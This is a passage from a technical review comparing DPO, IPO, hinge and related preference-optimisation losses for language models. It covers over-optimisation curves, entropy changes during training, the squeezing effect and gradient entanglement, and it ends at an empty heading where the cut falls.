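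For every loss, the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. What differed was the β that led there. The squared and truncated squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. (For DPO the optimum seems to be broad, since another passage in the paper puts its best overall results near β = 1.)

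At large values of β, KL divergence was lowest with the two squared losses, higher with the hinge loss, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. At small values, all the losses gave similar KL divergence, as one would expect if the squared penalty controls it poorly far from the reference model.

This order supports the explanation based on tails better than the one based on curvature. If curvature at zero determined the order, the exponential loss would restrain the policy as firmly as the squared loss, and the hinge loss would restrain it least. In the experiment, the exponential loss grouped with DPO and the hinge loss fell in the middle. Both results fit the losses' slopes at large margins.

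A second test used human labels, and Google's PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries against those of the supervised model. All six losses had their highest win rates at a β between 0.1 and 1. Those win rates were similar, and head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1 were mostly even. For most of the losses, the best β was about ten times lower than in the first test, though the task was of the same kind. That change was bigger than most of the differences between losses.

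### Over-optimisation under the three losses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), cited earlier for DPO's decline during training, also covers IPO and the hinge loss. Rafailov and colleagues used the same three functions of βρ as Tang's group, so β has the same meaning in both studies. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

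Win rate rose and then fell with IPO and the hinge loss, as it did with DPO. DPO and the hinge loss performed similarly. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β, and its win rate declined less, hardly at all for the largest model. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model under every loss and began to get worse almost at once.

IPO may resist over-optimisation better than the other losses, or its runs may not have moved far enough from the reference model to pass the peak in performance and show a decline. The results from Tang's group fit the second explanation, because IPO followed much the same curve as the other losses but needed a smaller β to reach a given point on it. The Pythia experiments can't settle the question, because Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once and measured each win rate on 256 prompts.

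They also fitted the humps with a formula that Gao's group had found for RLHF. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each case,

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

This curve rises from zero, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as this formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall as the square root of KL divergence grows, but they don't show that this formula is the best one.

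Some of the decline comes from length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well summary length predicts the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Length predicted it best for the smallest model and for runs held to a low KL divergence, which suggests that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL limit learns the easiest feature first. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline.

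### DPO and IPO with equal tuning

A new loss often outperforms older ones in the paper that introduces it, where the older methods may have been tuned less. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave eight methods the same two-stage training and searched over at least six values of β for each, along with several learning rates. The work took about 651 GPU-days. The eight methods included DPO and IPO, both with summed log-probabilities, but no hinge loss. The table converts the paper's IPO settings from the original τ to the common scale.

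| Task and model | DPO score | IPO score | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (win rate, %) | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.2 3B (length-controlled win rate, %) | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B (length-controlled win rate, %) | 26.8 | 28.2 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B (average success, %) | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
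| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B (average success, %) | 32.8 | 32.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The largest gap is 1.4 points in IPO's favour, on a benchmark where each score has a standard deviation of about 0.8. Averaging each method's three best configurations narrows that gap to 0.9. On ArenaHard, another benchmark of open-ended instructions, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 19.0 with DPO and 19.1 with IPO. IPO's best β is at or below DPO's in every row. This is consistent with the finding that the squared loss restrains the policy more at a given β. The grids were coarse, so the exact ratios mean little.

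The best settings for the 8-billion-parameter model may also explain why the scores are so close. An IPO β of 0.002 sets a target of 500 nats for each pair. At a margin of 100 nats, IPO's push would still have 80 per cent of its initial strength, and DPO's, at β = 0.003, would have 85 per cent. Both losses are nearly straight lines in that range, so the learning rate and the single pass through the data limit the margin more than the losses do. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did best with an IPO target of only 10 nats, and its two scores were just as close.

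Gorbatovski and colleagues did find one design choice that mattered. Four of the methods, including DPO and IPO, use only the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first group averaged 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2, and every method in it beat every method in the second group. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between the group averages was only 0.5 points.

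Their explanation is that a loss on separate scores also depends on the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and a model of limited capacity uses some of that capacity to adjust the level. A loss on the difference does not change if both scores rise or fall by the same amount. The hinge loss on ρ also has this property, so it belongs with DPO and IPO.

The reference model helped when the initial supervised training was short. With 1 to 5 per cent of the usual fine-tuning data, DPO and IPO did better than the two difference-based methods without a reference model. From about 10 per cent upwards, all eight methods were within 5 per cent of their full-data scores.

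### How much the criticism of DPO matters in practice

Azar and colleagues introduced IPO because DPO's best policy ignores the reference model when preferences are certain. Tang and colleagues, a group that includes Azar's co-authors, reply that real preferences are "almost never deterministic" and that DPO is then reasonably well behaved. The table of best margins partly supports them, since DPO's target is modest and finite at p = 0.8 and grows far beyond those of the other two losses only near p = 1.

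The reply is about people, but training uses datasets, and some public datasets have only one label for each prompt, as Hu and colleagues point out. The original criticism of DPO's optimum therefore still applies to those datasets.

A stronger defence of DPO is that practical training stops before the loss reaches its optimum. In the Pythia experiments, the KL divergence after one pass through the data clearly depended on β for all three losses, including DPO. In the T5 experiments, each loss reached about the same peak performance with some combination of β and stopping point. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute DPO's good results to early stopping, weight decay and other limits on practical training, rather than to the minimum of its loss.

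Early stopping requires developers to know when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with two figures that a training run already produces, the loss and the share of pairs the policy ranks correctly relative to the reference model. For DPO and the hinge loss, neither figure was closely related to the win rate. For IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Developers therefore need to generate text and judge it during training, which removes some of the simplicity that made direct methods attractive.

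Early stopping also weakens the claim that DPO solves the RLHF problem. Hu and colleagues trained one small policy with DPO and another with the KL-penalised objective, using the true reward. The two policies matched without further constraints. When they added the same weight penalty to both, the policies differed, and a larger penalty increased the difference.

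## An experiment that tracked entropy under all three losses

Tang's and Rafailov's groups compared the three losses by win rate and KL divergence, neither of which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. Shi and colleagues tracked that spread throughout training. Under DPO and IPO, top-10 entropy rose and then fell. Under a hinge loss, it kept rising while the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens fell. They suggest that different regularisation could explain the difference, but their hinge runs differed from the others in several ways at once.

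### Models, data and scoring

The experiments started from two instruction-tuned models, an unreleased one with 7 billion parameters and Cohere's Command R, which has 35 billion. One dataset was a paired version of UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-graded responses. The paired version had 62,600 training examples and 647 evaluation examples. The other dataset, BinarizedPref, is private and has more than 100,000 examples, including conversations in several languages, synthetic code, tool use and safety.

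The team tried six values of β for DPO, six of τ for IPO and six of α for the hinge loss, where α weights the extra term on the chosen response. They kept the hinge loss's target margin at 1. Each run made at most one pass through the data, which takes about 1,960 steps on UltraFeedback at a batch size of 32. The team checked progress every 50 steps.

To measure quality, the researchers had each model answer 433 prompts, including coding, reasoning and closed question answering. A reward model scored each answer and a competitor's answer to the same prompt, and the logistic function converted the difference into a win probability, so a reward 1 point higher than the competitor's gives 0.73. The main results use GPT-3.5 Turbo as the competitor, and results against four other models were similar. The printed formula subtracts the trained model's reward from the competitor's, which would give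 the competitor's chance of winning. This is probably a slip, because the discussion treats high values as good. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but no people judged the answers.

### Middling likelihoods did best

Win probability was highest when the chosen responses had an intermediate likelihood. A quadratic curve relating win probability to the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses had 24 per cent less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26 per cent less for the larger. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, but one extra parameter would rarely cut the error by a quarter by chance. However, many of the points come from successive stages of the same run, so they are not independent.

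Large margins between chosen and rejected responses did not help either. For DPO and IPO on UltraFeedback, the runs with the largest margins lost win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data. The runs that combined the highest likelihood for chosen responses with the lowest for rejected ones did not produce the best results.

Answer length doesn't seem to explain this. Its correlation with the likelihood of the chosen responses was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, and neither differed significantly from zero.

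### Two patterns of entropy

The losses had different effects on the 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. Under DPO and IPO, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell during training, while top-10 entropy rose and then fell. Entropy often started to fall when win probability peaked. Under the hinge loss, entropy did not reverse in this way, and top-10 probability mass declined.

An appendix covers the other runs. The table summarises how Shi and colleagues describe the curves.

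| Model and data | Loss | Top-10 entropy | Top-10 mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, UltraFeedback | DPO and IPO | Rises, then falls | No fall described |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | Hinge | Keeps rising | Falls |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | IPO plus a likelihood term | Turns downwards in over-optimised runs | No fall |
| 7B, BinarizedPref | All three | Very low in the weakest runs | No fall |
| 35B, BinarizedPref | All three | Drops after 500 steps in the DPO and IPO runs with the clearest decline | No fall |

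Results from both model sizes and both datasets support the finding that entropy falls under DPO and IPO. The 35-billion-parameter runs are the clearest case, because top-10 mass held steady while entropy and win probability fell. In the smaller model on BinarizedPref, entropy and win probability later recovered together.

The pattern under hinge loss was seen with only one model and one dataset. On BinarizedPref, hinge loss did not reduce the total probability of the top ten tokens, even with the same 7-billion-parameter model.

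### How falling entropy could damage the output

Shi and colleagues attribute the shape of the DPO and IPO curves to two stages. At first, the tokens in the chosen response are the most likely. As training lowers their probability towards that of the alternatives, the distribution becomes more even and the model produces more varied text. Later, the alternatives become more likely than the chosen tokens and take most of the probability, so the distribution is concentrated again, but on tokens that people did not prefer.

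Entropy can rise and then fall while the preferred token's probability only falls. If there are two possible tokens and the preferred one's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, where the two are equally likely, and then falls to 0.47 bits.

The evidence for this account is indirect. The log-likelihoods come from written responses in the validation set, but the paper describes entropy as a property of the model's outputs. If the entropy was measured on text the model generated, the two curves come from different contexts. Shi and colleagues also don't report where the preferred token ranked among the top ten, which would show directly whether other tokens had overtaken it.

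A fall in the average log-probability doesn't show that the preferred token has lost its lead at most positions, because a large drop in a single token also lowers the average. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examined a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters after DPO. For most tokens, the log-probability had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that lost most in each response had typically dropped by about 10 nats. In a 200-token response, a 10-nat drop in one token lowers the average by 0.05 nats.

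The squeezing effect could also explain the later fall in entropy, without any overtaking. This effect moves probability towards tokens that are already likely, and it grows stronger as the rejected response becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the late phase of DPO training to it.

### Draining mass and language switching

When probability shifts away from the ten most likely tokens, a model picks unsuitable tokens more often. Shi and colleagues give the example of code-switching, in which the model changes language partway through an answer. They cite earlier research that found code-switching more likely when the distribution is flat and the sampling pool is large. One stray word can affect the rest of the answer, because the model conditions every later token on it.

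The paper doesn't report how often its hinge models switched languages, and its sampling settings would have prevented many such errors. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares the probabilities, and a token ranked eleventh or lower can appear only if the top ten together hold less than 75 per cent of the probability at that temperature.

Suppose ten tokens have a probability of 0.03 each and 700 others have 0.001 each. Sharpening raises the top ten's combined probability from 30 to 93 per cent, so the model would never choose the other 700. A smoother tail would offer less protection against sampling from outside the top ten, and a few positions may have a much flatter distribution than the average suggests. Still, the drop in quality under the hinge loss may come more from the top ten tokens becoming more equal than from sampling outside them.

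### An ambiguity in the entropy formula

The printed formula has a maximum of 3.32 bits, but the footnote gives the maximum as 1. Shi and colleagues don't state outright whether they rescaled the ten probabilities to sum to one.

Part of the rise in entropy in the hinge runs could occur because the top-10 probabilities were not rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the rescaled entropy of the top ten tokens stays at 0.80 bits while their total probability falls from 1 to 0.8. The unrescaled entropy then rises from 0.80 to 0.90 bits, although the ten tokens are no more equal than before. A fall in total probability has this effect whenever the total is close to 1 and the rescaled entropy is below about 1.44 bits, which is common for text that is predictable to the model.

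They probably did rescale, but only curves recalculated with rescaled probabilities, or with entropy over the whole vocabulary, would settle it.

### The two warning signs

Shi and colleagues propose using entropy and top-10 mass as warnings that training has gone too far. Developers could stop once entropy falls below a threshold, or strengthen a regulariser when either measure declines. The idea is attractive because the model already computes the probabilities these measures need, whereas measuring a win rate requires generating and judging text. In Rafailov's experiments, the other signals that are easy to compute, training loss and ranking accuracy, had little relation to DPO's win rate.

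Shi and colleagues call the two signs reliable, including in their ICML 2025 abstract, but their experiments support a weaker claim. They identified the signs from training curves and then found broadly similar patterns in further runs, but they did not fix a threshold in advance and test it. They also didn't compare stopping on entropy with stopping at a given KL divergence or after a fixed number of steps. Since likelihood, margin, entropy and KL divergence all change during training, any of them might mark the peak about as well.

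Developers would also need both measures. Entropy fell as performance declined under DPO and IPO, but it rose during the decline in the hinge runs, so someone tracking only entropy would have missed the problem there. A single threshold is also unlikely to work for all tasks. Shi and colleagues give the example of a request for a random number between 0 and 10, for which a good model should have high entropy.

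### Output variety and factual recall

Within each loss, runs that assigned lower probability to the chosen responses used more varied wording across prompts, as measured by adjusted n-gram counts. Early in training, more varied wording was associated with a higher win probability. Under DPO and IPO, variety kept increasing after entropy and win probability had started to fall. The n-gram count counts a nonsensical phrase the same as an original one, so it can't show when variety stops being useful.

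DPO's effect on the variety among several answers to one prompt depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues measured this variety for Olmo 3 on eight sets of non-reasoning prompts, using an adjusted n-gram score. In the standard instruction-following version, the DPO stage raised the score on five sets and lowered it on three. The two largest changes were in news summarisation, where the score rose from 0.71 to 0.84 on one dataset and fell from 0.99 to 0.77 on another. In the version trained to reason step by step, the score rose on seven sets and stayed the same on one.

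Shi and colleagues tested factual recall on 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestionsOpen and 7,993 from TriviaQA. They scored answers by word-level F1, which is lower when an answer omits words in the reference answer or adds others. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better on both datasets.

That scoring rule favours short answers. When asked where Dakar is on the world map, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100 per cent. A model with a middling likelihood also named Senegal, but in two sentences, and scored 8.7 per cent. The rule gives that score to an answer with one matching word out of 22, ignoring articles.

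Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge the NaturalQuestionsOpen answers for correctness instead. Scores were higher overall, but the trend was similar, so brevity is not the whole explanation. They interpret the trend as better memorisation of facts. The high-likelihood models may also have moved less from their starting point and so lost less of their existing knowledge.

### Adding a likelihood term

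Developers often try to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely by adding a term to the loss:

−λ log π(y_w|x)

Shi and colleagues added it to DPO with three values of β and four of λ, for the smaller model on UltraFeedback and the larger one on BinarizedPref. They also added it to IPO, with three values of τ and four of λ, for the smaller model on UltraFeedback.

The term mattered only where it changed the likelihood of the chosen response. At some values of β it barely changed that likelihood, and win probability stayed about the same regardless of λ. In the 35-billion-parameter runs, models with similar likelihoods had similar trends in win probability and output diversity, even when their settings differed.

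Performance did not always improve in the runs where the term raised the likelihood. If a small fall in the chosen response's probability helps improve a model's answers, preventing that fall removes some of the benefit. Entropy also still changed direction in ways that coincided with over-optimisation, so the term can adjust likelihood but does not protect against training for too long.

### Whether regularisation explains the contrast

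Shi and colleagues explain the hinge curves in a single sentence, attributing them to the different forms of regularisation that DPO and IPO apply. The losses they used do differ in this way, but the runs differed in four respects.

| | DPO and IPO runs | Hinge runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the loss | Logistic or squared | Hinge |
| Reference model in the margin | Yes | No |
| Extra term on the chosen response | None in the main runs | Yes, weighted by α |
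| Log-probabilities | Summed over tokens | Averaged over tokens |

Unlike β and τ, α does not rescale the margin, so the hinge experiments include no equivalent of a DPO run with a tighter or looser limit on the margin.

Whether a loss sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens makes a large difference to its target margin. For two 200-token responses, the hinge loss's target is 200 nats in total, compared with 5 for IPO at τ = 0.1. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes on the total margin for such a pair, assuming the reference model gives both responses the same probability. A negative number means the loss narrows the margin.

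| Total margin (nats) | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | Hinge on averages, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.005 | −0.5 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | −1.9 | 0.005 |
| 250 | Almost 0 | −4.9 | 0 |

The Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so changes down a column are more informative than comparisons across a row. By 30 nats, DPO's push has fallen to a tenth of its initial strength and IPO's has reversed, but the hinge still pushes at full strength at 100 nats. Most pairs probably wouldn't reach the target within one pass through the data, so the hinge would keep pushing on them throughout.

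The target also forces the model to suppress rejected responses. Suppose both responses start with an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token. Even if training made every token of the chosen response certain, the average margin would reach only 0.5. To meet the target, the rejected response's log-probability would have to fall by at least 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats in total.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a different loss, which combined length-averaged DPO with a likelihood term on the chosen response. The implicit reward of the chosen response stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while that of the rejected response fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from suppressing the rejected response. According to the paper, this is consistent with the squeezing effect, which would concentrate probability instead of moving it out of the top ten tokens. Length-averaging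 and suppression may therefore not be enough to produce the hinge pattern.

Averaging also makes the hinge loss's extra term less responsive, assuming Shi and colleagues used averages there too. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response becomes e^100 times less likely, but the weight on the term rises only from 0.73α to 0.82α. The term therefore pushes the response's probability up almost as hard when it is stable as when it is collapsing.

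This term alone is unlikely to have caused the fall in top-10 mass. The IPO runs also had a likelihood term that raises the chosen response's probability, and their top-10 mass did not fall.

The BinarizedPref results are also hard to explain by regularisation alone. The model and the hinge loss were the same as in the UltraFeedback runs, but the probability mass stayed in the top ten tokens, so the data must matter too. BinarizedPref is larger and more specialised, and its pairs may differ in length or similarity, but Shi and colleagues don't test which of these properties is responsible.

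### Runs that would separate the causes

The most useful single run would apply the hinge loss to the same reference-adjusted margin as DPO and IPO, with summed log-probabilities and no extra term. *BPO* (2024) formulates the hinge loss this way.

If entropy then rose and fell as it did under DPO, the shape of the hinge would not be the cause of the original contrast. If entropy kept rising and top-10 mass declined, the shape would be the most likely cause. β would have to be small enough for the loss to keep increasing the margin between preferred and rejected responses. At β = 0.1, the loss stops doing so once the margin reaches 10 nats, and training might end before any late change appears.

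Restoring the other differences one at a time would take three more runs, one with averages, one with the raw margin and one with the extra term. Averaging can also be tested from the other side, by training DPO on

β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))/|y_w| − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))/|y_l|]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and the logistic loss applies to the whole expression. For 200-token responses, β = 0.1 with sums over tokens corresponds to β = 20 with averages. The averaged version is already in use. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes it as more stable than ordinary DPO, and *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) includes it in a family of length-normalised losses.

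All of these runs should use UltraFeedback, the only dataset on which the mass declined. They should report entropy at equal KL divergence as well as at equal steps. If entropy were compared only at equal steps, a loss that moves the model faster would seem to affect entropy differently even when it had only moved the model further along the same path. Outside researchers would need another starting model because the 7-billion-parameter one is not public.

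### Later measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared entropy under all three losses again. The later results mostly concern DPO, and most compare only the start and end of training.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured entropy in the Zephyr series of models on 200 questions, with answers of up to 100 tokens. Average entropy per token fell 34 per cent, from 1.175 to 0.776, which the paper attributes to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) trained a model to write image captions and found that ordinary DPO often put more than 80 per cent of the probability on the most likely token. A modified version that gives less weight to easy rejected responses kept that figure between 50 and 60 per cent.

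Both results fit the later part of the DPO curve, where entropy falls. They can't confirm the earlier rise, because they compare only the start and end of training, and entropy could have risen before it fell.

Researchers have mostly reported output quality for IPO and the hinge loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* includes IPO in its win rates, but its entropy results compare only DPO with the paper's own methods. *3D-Properties* (2024) found that IPO and SLiC eased some of DPO's problems, including the steep fall in the rejected response's likelihood, and partly improved mathematical reasoning. DPO did better at writing poems, a task where any extra variety under the other losses might have been expected to help.

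The closest later test of the loss's shape is in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025). Kim, Bae and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and several related losses, using the same starting model, β, learning rate and batch size for every run. IPO and SLiC-HF appear only in a separate table of win rates, but the losses compared here are all functions of v = βρ, so they differ only in shape. The table below gives each loss's slope at v = 3 as a multiple of its slope at the start of training, calculated from the formulas.

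| Loss | Formula | Push at v = 3, relative to the start | Entropy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 3.51 |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−v)) | 0.09 | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | e^(−v) − v | 0.52 | 2.90 |
| LSIF | e^(−2v) − 2e^v | 10 | 2.91 |

The KLIEP and LSIF losses come from statistical methods for estimating the ratio between two distributions. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, both have the same optimal policy as DPO. KLIEP's push never falls below half its initial strength, and LSIF's grows as the margin widens. Both left entropy slightly higher than DPO did, so in these runs a push that persists at large margins did not by itself concentrate probability more.

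Other loss shapes changed entropy more. It ended between 2.30 and 2.53 with four losses from an earlier method called f-PO, and at 3.01 with a scaled loss that Kim and colleagues designed. The range across all these shapes is 0.71, the same as the drop from the starting model to DPO. However, each figure comes from one β and the end of training, and the paper doesn't compare the models at equal KL divergence, so some of the range may reflect how far each run had moved from the starting model.

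The ranking of the losses by entropy also changed with the task. One of the f-PO losses gave lower entropy than DPO in dialogue (2.53 against 2.80), but higher entropy when a GPT-J model summarised Reddit posts at a temperature of 0.25 (0.302 against 0.276).

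## Why probability can leave both responses

DPO, IPO and hinge losses all train on the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses, and that difference can grow while both responses become less likely. This happens partly because of the softmax, which works the same way under every loss, and partly because the network uses the same parameters for different pieces of text.

### Before and after the responses diverge

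Raising the logit of token i changes the log-probability of token y at the rate

∂ log p_y / ∂z_i = 1[i = y] − p_i

where 1[i = y] is 1 if i and y are the same token and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen response is "It is Canberra, a planned city" and the rejected one is "It is Sydney, I think". Both begin with "It is", so at those positions the same token follows the same text, and the two log-probabilities cancel in the margin.

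At the next position the tokens differ, but the preceding text is still the same. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes the p_i terms, with w for the chosen token and l for the rejected one:

(1[i = w] − p_i) − (1[i = l] − p_i) = 1[i = w] − 1[i = l]

If the logits could move freely, the logit of "Canberra" would rise, the logit of "Sydney" would fall by the same amount, and no other logit would move. "Canberra" would then certainly become more likely.

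From there on, the preceding texts differ. The model has separate probabilities for the text after "Sydney" and the text after "Canberra", so the updates from the two responses do not cancel. Training only lowers the probabilities of the remaining tokens in the rejected response. In a step of size η, the logit of the rejected token falls by η(1 − p_l) and the logit of every other token rises by ηp_i, so the most likely of the other tokens gain most. For the remaining tokens of the chosen response, these changes have the opposite signs.

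The table applies downward pushes with η = 1 to a position with four possible tokens.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| One push on D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| One push on A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.66 |
| Two pushes on A | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.65 |
| Three pushes on A | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
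| Four pushes on A | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, also makes B and C less likely, and A gains everything the other three lose. For a small step, a token other than the rejected one gains probability only if

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_l

The sum of squares here is 0.435. If D is the rejected token, the threshold is 0.385, and only A's probability exceeds it. If A is the rejected token, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains probability. The threshold rises as the distribution becomes more peaked and as the rejected token becomes less likely.

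Repeatedly pushing A down raises entropy and then lowers it, because B overtakes A and further pushes then strengthen B. This suggests one explanation for the rise and fall in entropy that Shi and colleagues saw in DPO and IPO runs. Early in training, many tokens in the rejected responses are still likely, so pushing them down flattens the distribution. Once they are unlikely, the same push concentrates it. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and those experiments did not test it. Upward pushes on the chosen tokens could also make entropy rise and then fall. From the starting row, one upward push on D raises entropy to 1.84 bits, and one on A lowers it to 1.21.

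### What the loss contributes

In the gradients derived earlier, the shape of the loss affects only the weight on the difference ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x). *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights on the two responses separately for 13 methods, including DPO, IPO and hinge loss.

| Loss | Weight on the chosen response | Weight on the rejected response | As the margin grows |
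|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βρ) | The same | Both shrink towards zero |
| IPO | 2(1/(2τ) − ρ) | The same | Both reach zero at the target, then change sign |
| SLiC-HF, with the chosen response as its target text | 1 + λ, then λ | 1, then 0 | The push on the rejected response stops at δ |

None of these weights depends directly on how likely the rejected response already is. If another model wrote that response, the policy may give it a very low probability from the start. Since ρ is zero when training begins, DPO and IPO still push that probability down with their full initial weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* calls such responses easy negatives and attributes DPO's instability to them, because DPO's declining weight often doesn't shrink enough to control their gradient.

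Unlike a hinge on ρ, the original SLiC-HF avoids some of these pushes, because the raw margin may already exceed δ when the rejected response is very improbable.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named the squeezing effect and analysed it in a softmax classifier with fixed input features. They proved that pushing down on one label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. When the distribution is very peaked, the probability of every label except that most likely one falls.

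A classifier with 50 classes illustrates where probability goes when one class is pushed down. When all the classes started at about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. In a second case, classes 5 to 11 held most of the probability. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

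Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models, on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many possible responses, including the chosen and rejected ones, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under DPO, all of these became less likely, although in some runs the chosen response briefly became more likely first.

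To find where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself only from −130 to −90. The model was now giving much more probability to its top-ranked tokens, which need not form a good answer.

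This is good evidence that DPO concentrated the distribution, but less direct evidence that squeezing was the cause. The squeezing argument is about positions in the rejected response, whereas the measurement was taken at positions in the chosen one, where DPO directly raises the probability of the chosen tokens. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this upward push cancels the squeezing effect when the two contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when they are dissimilar. In that case, the effect would have to spread from the rejected response to the chosen one through the model's shared parameters.

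Two further results fit their account. The more supervised training a model had before DPO, the faster its log-probabilities fell during DPO, as expected if supervised training makes the distribution more peaked. They also tried supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version won 47 per cent of comparisons with the standard one before DPO. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60 per cent according to Claude 3 Haiku. Its first-choice tokens also gained probability more slowly than the standard version's.

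### Gradient entanglement

A network has no separate set of logits for each text, so an update meant for one response also affects the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately

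Δ log π(y_w|x) = C (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δ log π(y_l|x) = C (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the learning rate times the weight from the loss. The margin grows by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, but the individual changes can have either sign.

Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4 and ‖g_l‖² is 9. If the inner product g_w·g_l is 2, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 2C and the rejected one's falls by 7C, as intended. If the inner product is 5, the chosen response's log-probability falls by C and the rejected one's falls by 4C. If the inner product is 5 but ‖g_w‖² is 9 and ‖g_l‖² is 4, both responses become more likely. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall.

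C includes the weight from the loss, so for DPO and IPO that weight doesn't affect the sign of either change unless an IPO margin has passed its target.

The inner product tends to be large when the responses share tokens after the point where they diverge. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive." and "Negative.", DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen response. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen response's log-probability fell, and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

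The softmax gradient explains why the probability of shared words can fall in both responses. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.95 after the chosen label, "Positive", and 0.90 after the rejected label, "Negative". Its logit gets an upward push of 0.05 in the first context and a downward push of 0.10 in the second. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is downwards in both. Each further shared word adds to the drop in the responses' probabilities. This effect depends on the shared words being more likely after the chosen label than after the rejected one, which Yuan and colleagues assume in their proof.

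Yuan and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with ten losses. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the version of IPO that averages over tokens lowered both average log-probabilities. SLiC-HF made the chosen response more likely because of its supervised term, not its hinge. They used the chosen response as the target of that term, which increases the weight on the chosen response without changing the weight on the rejected one. Other losses with such a term, including one with a logistic shape, also made the chosen response more likely.

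### Likelihood displacement

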